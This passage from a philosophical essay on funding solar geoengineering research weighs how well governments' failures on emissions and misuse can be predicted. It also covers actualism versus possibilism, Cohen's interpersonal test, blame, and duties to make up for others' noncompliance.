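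All of these calculations also treat the value of deployment as a single number, regardless of who gains and who loses. Winsberg doubts that everyone will accept this. He imagines a scheme that would give 10 units of utility to each person in 90% of the world's population and take 40 from each of the rest. The average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, which would satisfy a simple utilitarian. Others would accept the scheme only if the winners compensated the losers. Still others would say that money can't make up for some of the losses, or that corrupt governments would stop it from reaching the people who needed it.

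The answer can change again if we follow Kitcher and look only at people who are already badly off. Suppose SAI would disrupt the monsoon in a poor farming region, so that its people would lose 5 even if SAI was safe for the world as a whole, and 10 if it wasn't. With *d* at 0.4, their expected loss without research is 0.4 × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10) = 3.6. If governments used the research perfectly, this would fall to 0.2 × 5 = 1, so even people who are bound to lose from SAI might want the research. But if *m* is 0.5, their expected loss with research would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 5. Research would then be worse for them, even though it would be better for the world in total, at −2 compared with −2.4.

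## How well can policymakers' failures be predicted?

People who expect policymakers to fail may be predicting that governments will cut emissions too little whatever researchers do, that research on SAI will make governments cut even less, or that somebody will use SAI badly once it is available. The evidence for these predictions is very different. Governments have been cutting emissions too slowly for decades, whereas nobody has ever run a solar geoengineering programme large enough to cool the planet. Someone who is sure of one prediction can still easily feel sure of the others, since all three concern the same governments.

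### Will mitigation fall short anyway?

The Paris Agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C while aiming for 1.5°C. Each year UNEP compares what governments are doing about emissions with what that goal requires. Its *Emissions Gap Report* of October 2026 projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and more after that, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If countries carried out all their climate pledges, which go further than their policies, warming would reach 2.6°C. If they also met their net-zero targets, it would reach about 2.1°C, which would still miss the goal.

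UNEP no longer thinks that anyone can keep warming to 1.5°C throughout the century. The best path it still considers possible peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. It requires much deeper cuts than countries have pledged, as figures in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, show:

| Cuts from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
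|---|---|---|
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Pledged | 5–8% | 11–15% |

UNEP estimates that even if countries kept their pledges, the world would emit 16 billion tonnes more greenhouse gases in 2035 than the path back to 1.5°C allows, and 6 billion more than the path below 2°C allows. The gaps are wider under current policies. For comparison, the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. These figures convert other gases into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

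The required cuts are also far faster than any that governments have managed. To return warming to 1.5°C, they would have to cut emissions by an average of 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035. Their pledges, on the most ambitious reading, would cut emissions by about 1.6% a year. Over the past decade, emissions have grown by 0.8% a year.

However, a projection based on current policies describes what would happen if those policies stayed fixed, not what governments will do. To predict that mitigation will fall short, we also have to assume that governments won't tighten their policies enough, and we have to look at their past behavior to support that assumption.

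According to Holder in *UNEP*, an earlier edition of the report called for emissions cuts of at least 7.6% every year over the following decade. Governments made no such cuts. Because the 7.6% was a requirement, not a forecast, this doesn't show that UNEP predicts badly. It does count against expecting governments to act because they know what is needed. *UNEP says emissions must nearly halve by 2035 to limit global warming* (2026) reports that Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, told The Guardian, "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed". Philosophers stipulate that Professor Procrastinate would neglect her review, whereas governments' failure to make the cuts is documented.

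Forecasts of energy use, by contrast, have been too pessimistic. Since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasters expected, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since. A pessimist in 2015 would have been right that governments would miss the 1.5°C target, but could easily have overestimated how much coal and oil the world would burn.

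UNEP's temperature projections have also changed. Its projection under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, and was still 2.8°C in 2026. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the fall to changes in method. The projection under countries' pledges rose from between 2.3 and 2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026. According to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, attributed the worse outlook to upward revisions of past emissions and to the United States' formal withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

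Projections based on countries' promises have changed less. The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026) recalls that five years earlier, before the Glasgow climate summit, UNEP calculated that net-zero pledges could bring warming down to 2.2°C. The figure is now 2.1°C. In a separate report in September 2026, UNEP put the peak at 1.8°C if countries carried out their plans and met their net-zero targets, according to Argus Media. The two reports may use different methods or count different targets, but the 0.3°C difference between them, from the same organisation a month apart, is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as exact.

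A funder can therefore be practically certain that the world will pass 1.5°C. She can also be very confident that governments will cut emissions too slowly over the next decade to keep warming below 2°C, because they would have to go well beyond pledges they are already failing to meet. She should be much less confident about how large the shortfall will be by 2100, since that depends on technologies and governments that don't exist yet. The size of the shortfall matters because SAI would have much more warming to offset in a world heading for 2.8°C than in one heading for 2.1°C.

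The prediction is also about governments' combined emissions. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion. A funder who knows that the combined figure will be too high still doesn't know how any particular government will behave, and only a few governments might run an SAI programme.

### Will research make it fall shorter?

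The moral hazard objection predicts that governments will fail more if SAI is studied than if it isn't. Evidence that they are failing now is not enough to support this, because they could be failing for reasons unrelated to SAI and would then fail just as badly if nobody studied it. We will also see only one of the two futures being compared.

The record of emissions doesn't show whether solar geoengineering research weakens efforts to cut them. According to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, funders gave about 340 million dollars to this research between 2007 and 2025. Clark counted just over 100 million up to 2021, so most of the money has probably arrived since then. Emissions grew more slowly in the years when the research was expanding than in the decades before it. But solar panels were also getting cheaper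 and governments had signed the Paris Agreement, so emissions might have grown more slowly still without the research.

The moral hazard objection takes its name from insurance. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, give the example of an owner who doesn't install expensive fire protection because the building is insured. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, point out that the insurer and the owner are different people. They think "risk compensation" is a better name when the same person adopts a safety measure and then takes more risks. A government that deployed SAI and slowed its own emissions cuts would be compensating in this sense. A research council is more like the insurer, since it provides the protection and somebody else decides how careful to be.

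Jebari and colleagues take from earlier work by Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield three ways in which considering a climate technology might weaken mitigation:

- **Individuals might change their behaviour.** Someone who has heard that SAI could cool the planet might see less reason to fly less or to vote for a carbon tax.
- **The public debate might change.** People might come to see SAI and emissions cuts as alternatives, so that arguing for one sounds like arguing against the other.
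- **Powerful interests might use it.** An oil company might cite SAI when it lobbies against climate laws, whether or not any voter has changed her mind.

Experiments on members of the public are best at testing the first of these. Suppose an experimenter gives 500 people a text about SAI and another 500 a text about something else, then asks whether they support a carbon tax. If half of each group say yes, the result would rule out a difference of more than about 6 percentage points in either direction, with 95% confidence. That would be evidence against the idea that people become less supportive of cutting emissions as soon as they hear about SAI.

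Such a study would be much weaker evidence about governments. The participants would have read one text, whereas a working technology might be in the news for years, with companies paying to promote it. They would also be answering as individuals. Ministers have to deal with party colleagues, budgets and lobbyists, and can put off an unpopular law without deciding it is unnecessary.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. Wagner and Zizzamia encourage opponents of solar geoengineering to use the idea to draw attention to climate change, an effect they call an "inverse moral hazard". Someone alarmed that scientists are thinking about dimming the sun might well want faster emissions cuts. If a tenth of people reacted this way and another tenth relaxed, the experiment would show no average difference. But a climate bill would fail if those who relaxed included the few legislators whose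 votes it needed.

Lay samples still have some use, because governments in democracies pay some attention to voters. If voters don't relax, ministers have one less reason to. How useful the samples are depends on how closely policy follows public opinion. Gilens's finding about the power of the economic elite suggests that they may not be very useful in the United States.

An experiment on officials would come closer to the question, but officials may not say what they think. In September 2026, *Derrière les portes closes, la politique de géo-ingénierie solaire se déplace* (Hiar, 2026) cited two former government insiders who said that policymakers in the United States and the European Union regard the technology as a possible way to limit warming but aren't yet ready to say so in public. If that is right, a questionnaire might measure what officials think they ought to say. But officials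 can consider SAI without cutting back on mitigation, and two people's impressions can't show that anyone has cut back.

Jebari and colleagues think the question is badly framed. They see one of the most pressing worries behind the debate as the fear that policymakers will promote unproven geoengineering instead of effective mitigation. They reply that policymakers can do both and, unlike insurers, can add other policies to keep mitigation from slackening. They compare SAI to a sea wall. Building one might make people more willing to emit, or it might remind them every day that the sea is rising, and the government can adopt further measures to encourage the better response. They also suggest that talk of moral hazard could weaken mitigation by making people think geoengineering can replace it.

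This is good advice for a government that wants to do both, but it is much less useful to a researcher trying to predict what governments will do. "Policymakers can do both" describes the best that governments could do. Critics of the research mostly accept it, but they doubt that governments *would* do both. Jebari and colleagues also say that replacing mitigation with geoengineering isn't really an option, because it wouldn't prevent the worst effects of climate change. But governments sometimes choose policies that won't work, particularly when the consequences come after they have left office.

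The United States shows how hard it would be to detect the effect of research on emissions, because emissions also change a lot for other reasons. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered. President Trump has called climate change a hoax, and a government that denies the problem doesn't need SAI as an excuse for not solving it.

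The first two routes could strengthen mitigation as well as weaken it, so a funder can't be confident even about the direction of the effect. The route through powerful interests is the most worrying, because fossil fuel companies have an obvious motive and an experiment on the public would mostly miss their influence. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but to decide whether the harm outweighs the benefit of research, we would still need to know how much future governments would cut their emissions.

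### Will somebody use it badly?

No government has ever used SAI, so we can't predict how governments would use it from how they have used it before. Volcanoes provide evidence about the physics. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about 0.5°C for a few years, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. But the eruption provides no evidence about how governments would choose where to use SAI, negotiate over how much to cool the planet, or decide when to stop.

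So far, governments have only decided whether to allow, fund or condemn solar geoengineering, and most of these decisions have been cautious. Mexico banned it above its territory after the startup Make Sunsets began launching balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico and the United States in 2022. Mathur reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency was examining what authority it would have to respond if the company scaled up.

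In 2025 the British government told a parliamentary committee that it had "no plans to deploy" the technology, as The Independent's *Government rules out plan to block out the sun* reports. But ARIA, a government-sponsored funding body, set aside about £50 million for research, and POST says the money will support five small outdoor experiments. A government that wanted to understand the risks before deciding would fund such research, though a critic might call it a first step towards deployment.

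The European Union has been similarly cautious. In April 2026 its Council, which represents the member governments, called for a moratorium on deployment, according to *RECENTI SVILUPPI DELLA GEOINGEGNERIA EVIDENZIANO I PERICOLI DELLA NORMALIZZAZIONE* (Church, 2026). This would reinforce an existing moratorium under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Mary Church, who campaigns on geoengineering for the Center for International Environmental Law, welcomes the Council's call but wants a permanent ban, which she says has growing support from African ministers and Pacific island states.

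These decisions are some evidence, though not very strong, that governments are not eager to dim the sun. Governments give up nothing by refusing to deploy a technology that isn't ready. They may change their minds after a terrible summer, and if Hiar's informants are right, some policymakers are already more interested than they admit. The countries most opposed to SAI also may not be the ones most likely to use it. The European Union's funding for detection research suggests that it is itself considering what others might do.

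The evidence is better that countries would find it hard to control SAI together. Church notes that governments have submitted two resolutions on geoengineering to the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members discuss environmental policy, and then withdrawn them. POST's contributors were concerned that no binding international framework deals specifically with the research, although existing rules could cover particular activities or places. Anyone who deployed SAI within the next few years would probably do it without a global agreement, but they might still do it carefully.

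Private money adds to the uncertainty. POST puts commercial and philanthropic funding at more than $60 million in 2025, compared with about $170 million from public sources since 2007. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American startup, has announced that it raised $60 million in venture capital. Cynthia Scharf of the Center for Future Generations, one of Hiar's two insiders, worries that unaccountable private funders could outspend governments. We would then need to predict what both companies and ministers will do, and companies have even less of a record to judge from.

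### The opposite mistake

Critics of research usually imagine governments doing too much with it. Governments could also do too little, by forbidding useful work or by refusing to use SAI even if it proved safe and badly needed.

Mexico's ban, a reaction to a startup's balloons, shows how this might happen. POST describes outdoor experiments that release between a kilogram and a tonne of material as small-scale, and the total that Make Sunsets had reported, about a tenth of a tonne, falls within that range. A rule strict enough to stop the company's releases could therefore also stop a university from studying how particles spread. That would be a loss if the university's results would have helped to show whether SAI was dangerous.

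Church would deny that much is lost. Like McKinnon, she argues that full testing would require large-scale use. If so, small experiments can't settle whether solar geoengineering is safe, but they might still settle narrower questions. POST explains that measurements from laboratories, volcanoes and, in some cases, carefully governed outdoor studies can improve the computer models on which most of the research depends. Church criticises UNEP's working paper of May 2026, which she otherwise approves of, for calling for more research.

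A permanent ban would have the same fault that Andow fears in a programme with too much momentum, because governments would no longer decide by weighing the reasons for and against deployment. They would refuse SAI after a good result as well as a bad one. This would matter even to a funder whose main worry is misuse. In the earlier example, where SAI has a 20% chance of being safe, governments always deployed it after a good result. If they did so only half the time, research would have half the benefit, and a smaller risk of misuse would be enough to outweigh it.

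Whether a ban counts as a failure depends on one's view of SAI. Church would see it as governments finally behaving well, while someone who thinks SAI could protect poor countries from extreme heat might see it as one of the worst things governments could do. Two people could therefore agree on what governments will do and still disagree about how likely those governments are to fail.

A funder can reasonably predict that countries won't soon agree on how to control SAI and that private companies will keep trying to develop it. Both conditions make misuse more likely. But they don't settle whether anyone will deploy SAI, whether those who do will ignore evidence that it is unsafe, or whether governments will refuse it when they shouldn't. A funder has no good evidence for putting the chance of misuse at 80% rather than 20%, and someone who chooses the higher figure is mostly expressing a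 low opinion of governments in general.

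## Who may treat whose failures as fixed?

Clark wants people to decide about SAI research on the assumption that the powerful will keep pursuing what they take to be their interests. But she says that planning around wrongdoing makes sense only for people who can expect to comply themselves. A fossil fuel executive can't coherently plan on the assumption that fossil fuel executives will keep acting wrongly, because her own choices help make it true. Clark warns her readers, whom she calls well-educated and relatively powerful, against making the same mistake.

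This limit needs qualification. Suppose ten oil companies are lobbying against a climate bill, and the bill will fail if at least eight of them lobby. If one executive called off her company's lobbying, the other nine would carry on and the bill would still fail, so she can plan on its failure. But she can't treat her own company's lobbying as fixed if she could end it today. A securitist would let her treat it as fixed if nothing she could decide today would stop it. When she says that oil executives will behave badly, she is partly predicting what other people will do and partly describing a choice she still has to make.

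### Cohen's interpersonal test

Clark supports her limit with a test from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen who writes with Timmerman). She calls it the "impersonal test", but Cohen calls it the interpersonal test in his 1992 lecture *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*. The name matters because the test involves taking an argument stated impersonally and considering what happens when a particular person says it to somebody else.

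Cohen considers an argument against reversing a tax cut by Nigel Lawson, a British chancellor who lowered the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Its premises are that inequality is justified when it makes the worst-off people better off, and that talented rich people produce more at 40%, which benefits the worst off. Cohen doesn't dispute either premise. He imagines a talented rich person making this argument to a poor person, who can ask, "Why would you work less hard at 60%?" An economist making the same argument wouldn't have to answer that question.

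His most dramatic example is a kidnapper. A friend of the family could reasonably argue that children should be with their parents, that this kidnapper won't return this child unless the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. The kidnapper could make the same argument, and its premises would be just as true, but he makes the second one true himself and can't justify doing so.

Cohen says that a policy has a "comprehensive justification" only if any member of society could justify it to any other member with the same argument. An argument that fails this test may still justify the policy, just as the parents in Cohen's kidnapping example may still be right to pay the ransom. Cohen accepts that policies for reducing crime also lack a comprehensive justification, because they respond to unjustified conduct. The same is true of SAI research if the argument for it is that governments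 will wrongly fail to cut emissions. That is no reason to stop the research, but people who make this argument and are themselves responsible for the failure have to explain why they aren't cutting emissions.

Suppose our oil executive says that the world needs SAI because fossil fuel companies will delay the energy transition. She may be right, and a government may be right to act on what she says, but anyone can ask her why her own company will delay it. Her warning could still be useful. Cohen points out that a kidnapper sometimes helps the parents by telling them how to get their child back. Likewise, if an executive admits that her company would use SAI research to fight regulation, a funder should take the admission seriously.

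A minister whose country produces 1% of the world's emissions is in a better position. When she says that governments won't cut emissions fast enough, she is mostly talking about other governments. Her case for research hardly depends on her own country's conduct, since the world would miss its targets even if her country met its own. But a voter can still ask her about the 1%, and other countries' failures don't explain why hers should fail too.

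Her audience can also matter. Cohen observes that our usual reasons for giving little to charity, such as needing a new roof, sound lame when we imagine offering them to people who will die without the money. A minister who tells her own voters that faster emissions cuts would cost too much might find this harder to say to a farmer whose rainfall SAI could disrupt.

A research council that refuses a grant because ministers would misuse the results can give that reason to anyone, including the ministers, if it has no control over what they do. But if the ministers would misuse the results only because the council attached no conditions to the grant, someone can reasonably ask why it attached none.

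The hardest case is a scientist who owns part of a cooling company and argues that governments should fund SAI research because private firms will otherwise develop it badly. Winsberg argues along similar lines but has no such stake. If she would take her work to investors unless the government paid for it, her argument has something in common with the kidnapper's. The comparison is harsh because, as Cohen says, withholding one's labour is very different from withholding a child. Still, her company makes it more likely that somebody would deploy SAI without public research, and she is using that likelihood as a reason for the public to pay her. The funder should find out how much of the danger would remain if she behaved well.

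### What should a friend tell Procrastinate?

A friend isn't responsible for Procrastinate's laziness, so the friend can treat it as fixed when advising her. Some philosophers have used this against possibilism. Their argument from advice goes roughly as follows:

1. Procrastinate would neglect the review whatever her friend said, so the friend ought to tell her that she ought to decline.
2. If that is what the friend ought to tell her, then it is true.
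3. So Procrastinate ought to decline, and possibilism is wrong.

Feldman rejects the second step. Giving advice is an act like any other, so the adviser ought to do the best she can. Usually that means telling the truth, but when things go wrong, "to advise in the best possible way, we must give false advice" (Feldman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His example is a contrary child, whom we have to tell to turn left so that he will turn right.

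The child shows that the second step isn't true in general. But he is a poor match for Procrastinate, because we can fool him only while he doesn't know what we are doing. If we explained why we had told him to turn left, he might go either way. Procrastinate's friend can say, "You'd put it off, and the student would end up with no job", and her advice will work at least as well. It is harder to believe that advice is false when the adviser can give all her reasons for it.

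Possibilists do better to appeal to the conditional advice, "If you aren't going to write it, decline", which the friend can give honestly. Both sides can then explain her advice, so the argument from advice can't settle the dispute.

### Advice that everyone can read

Suppose a scientific panel is writing a public report on SAI. The panel thinks governments ought to develop it and use it well, but that many would misuse it. If the panel were instead advising one minister in private, Feldman's reasoning might support telling her that SAI can't work, provided this would stop her from starting a reckless programme.

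A public report can't work like this, even if we set aside the panel's duty to be honest. One government might respond to an accurate report by starting a reckless programme, another by writing sensible rules, and a third by using it to detect somebody else's injections. It would be very hard to find a falsehood that led all three to act well. Other scientists would also check the report, and if they caught the panel lying, the panel would have less influence over the next decision.

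The panel therefore has to choose the best of the truthful reports it could write. It could say that governments ought to cut emissions and research SAI under shared rules, but that they ought not to fund the research if they won't adopt the rules. Without the first part, a government might conclude that it had no duty to adopt rules. Funders need the second part for guidance if governments won't adopt the rules, which may be the more likely case.

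A minister might still use the second part as an excuse: "We won't adopt the rules, so we needn't do the research." Whether this is reasonable depends on why the rules won't be adopted. If she could get them adopted by deciding today to propose them, she is like the dishonest professor, who could have dropped her plan to neglect the review. If parliament would reject the rules whatever she did, she can take their absence as given, as the panel does.

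### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

Clark's dam builders show how a prediction of failure could help to cause it. Suppose the five willing builders can finish the dam only if all of them keep working, and an engineer announces that they will give up. Each of them now has a reason to stop, because there is no point in working alone. They give up, and the engineer was right. But if she had announced that they would all carry on, they might have done so, and that forecast would have been right too, so she can't choose between the two by accuracy.

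Most forecasts would have a smaller effect. Suppose that when people expect governments to comply with probability *x*, the real probability is 0.2 + 0.5*x*, because governments try harder when they expect others to try. People now expect 60%, so the real probability is 50%. If a researcher publishes 50% and people believe her, the real probability falls to 45%. If she then publishes 45% and they believe that too, it falls to 42.5%. The only forecast that stays accurate after people believe it is 40%, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

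A researcher who published a forecast of 40% would therefore be accurate, but the chance of compliance would have been 50% if she had said nothing. In the earlier table comparing research with no research, compliance was worth 30 more than failure, so publishing the forecast would lower the expected value by 0.1 × 30 = 3. She should weigh this loss against the good the forecast would do, for instance by stopping a funder from starting a programme that governments would misuse. If she uses the prediction only for a decision of her own and keeps it private, there is no such loss. But her decision may reveal the prediction, especially if she is a prominent scientist who publicly abandons the field.

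Predictions of failure could also make failure seem normal. Cohen notes that when people argue about a policy in the third person, listeners don't always realize they can ask why the people concerned are disposed to act as they do. "Emissions will exceed the target" can sound like a weather forecast. If officials hear it every year, they may stop feeling that they owe anyone an explanation for missing the target. Forecasters can make this less likely by naming the governments whose policies would lead to the failure and saying what those governments could do differently.

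A gloomy forecast may instead alarm people into doing more, as UNEP presumably hopes when it publishes its emissions gap. A researcher who doesn't know which effect would be larger has little reason to make her forecast more optimistic than her evidence supports. False optimism could also mislead a funder into paying for research in the expectation of good conduct that never comes.

### Does planning around a failure excuse it?

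When a researcher abandons her work because a policymaker would misuse it, the policymaker is still to blame for being willing to misuse it. It is harder to assign blame when people plan around their own failings. Timmerman and Swenson start from a principle most people would accept, that someone is blameless for an act if it was permissible given her evidence and she did it for all the right reasons and none of the wrong ones. They show that this principle creates a problem for actualists.

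Their example is Tammy, who likes to torture animals and has caught a stray cat. She could let it go and never hurt an animal again. But if she let it go, she would choose to catch it again later and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortures it for five minutes now, she will leave it alone afterwards. Tammy knows this and tortures the cat now because she wants to avoid doing wrong. Actualists say she ought to torture it now, so by the principle she is blameless. If she hated doing it and did it only to spare the cat the longer torture, she might even deserve praise.

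Jackson and Pargetter can reply that, on their version of actualism, Tammy also ought not to torture the cat at all, so she has violated an obligation and may be to blame. But Timmerman and Swenson think many actualists will want an answer that doesn't require conflicting obligations.

Timmerman and Swenson suggest tracing the blame back to an earlier choice. Daisy has promised to go to a relative's birthday party but would rather play golf. On Friday she takes a drug that makes her forget the promise, and on Saturday she plays golf. By then she has no reason to think she is doing anything wrong, yet many philosophers would blame her for missing the party because she chose to take the drug. Similarly, if Tammy became cruel through her own past choices, an actualist can blame her for torturing the cat now, even though it is the least bad thing she would do. If she never had any chance to become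 a better person, Timmerman and Swenson think it is less implausible that she is blameless.

This also makes sense of some political cases. Suppose a government declines to start an SAI programme because it knows its own agencies would run the programme recklessly. If the government spent the previous ten years dismissing the officials who could have run it well, we can agree it is right to decline now and still blame it for being unable to do better. A new government that had just inherited those agencies would deserve much less blame, at least until it had time to reform them.

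People can also be to blame for an outcome that they wouldn't have prevented even if they had started to try. John sees a child drowning and is too lazy to attempt a rescue. He doesn't know that he would have failed anyway. In one version of the case, he would have remembered an appointment and turned back. In another, sharks would have killed him. Timmerman and Swenson think he is to blame for the child's death only in the version with the appointment. They propose that someone is to blame for a bad outcome if he was in a position to know what was at stake and could have prevented the outcome through a series of acts, each of which he would have been obligated to do, given his evidence, once he had done the earlier ones. John could have kept swimming despite the appointment, but he couldn't have got past the sharks.

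Suppose a minister never bothers to propose a carbon tax. If she would have dropped the bill halfway through, she is to blame for the lack of a tax. If parliament would have rejected the bill whatever she did, she is to blame for not trying, but the legislators are to blame for the lack of a tax. An actualist can accept all this and still think that a bill she would have abandoned wasn't worth starting.

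Possibilists also have trouble with blame. Larry is much like Apathetic Andy. He believes that he will give money to save three lives tomorrow only if he reads Singer tonight, but he plays video games instead, partly to give his opponents a little extra pleasure. Unlike Andy, he gives the money after all. He seems to deserve blame for taking the risk, but a possibilist has to say that, given his beliefs, he ought to have played. Timmerman and Swenson think the least bad option for possibilists is to accept that someone like Larry can be to blame whatever he does, even without any earlier fault of his own.

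In *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*, Timmerman separates guidance from blame, as he and Cohen do in the case of Gabi and her games console. People practically ought to plan around their failings but can still be to blame for them. This also seems the right way to treat the government with the reckless agencies. It can follow good advice about its failings without getting credit for having them.

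### Must those who comply make up for those who don't?

Planning around other people's failures may also mean doing some of their work. Clark cites Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* as one book that criticises moral theories for lacking guidance on what to do when others don't comply. Murphy argues that beneficence, the duty to benefit others, should not require a person who does her part to sacrifice more than it would if everyone else did theirs.

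Suppose the dam will protect a village downstream and takes 100 hours of work to build. Each of the ten builders should do 10 hours. If five of them drink coffee instead, the other five have to do 20 hours each to finish it. On Murphy's view, the five may do the extra work, but beneficence doesn't require more than 10 hours from any of them. If all five stopped at 10 hours, the dam would be half built and the village would flood.

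Murphy's limit reflects a real unfairness, since the idle builders are pushing their work onto everyone else. But the villagers didn't cause this, and it would be hard to tell one of them, "I've done my ten hours." The limit seems even less plausible in a rescue. Suppose two children are drowning, and you and the only other adult agree to save one each. If the other adult then walks away, you can't leave the second child in the water because he was somebody else's share. Surely people who comply sometimes have to do more than their share, at least when the extra burden is modest and the harm would be grave.

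Reflective's highest estimate for the research before any cooling is 1.4 billion dollars. Ten rich countries could split this by paying 140 million dollars each. If the research could be expected to do more good than harm, a country that had met its own emissions targets could hardly justify refusing to pay just because other countries had created the need for it.

However, a builder who works an extra ten hours gives up his own time, whereas a country that deployed SAI might change the rainfall in other countries. A duty to make up for other people's failures can require us to take on extra burdens, but it doesn't by itself entitle us to impose risks on people who have done nothing wrong. Doing the extra work can also encourage the coffee drinkers to sit out the next flood. The other builders could discourage this by charging them for the missing 50 hours, if they could enforce payment.
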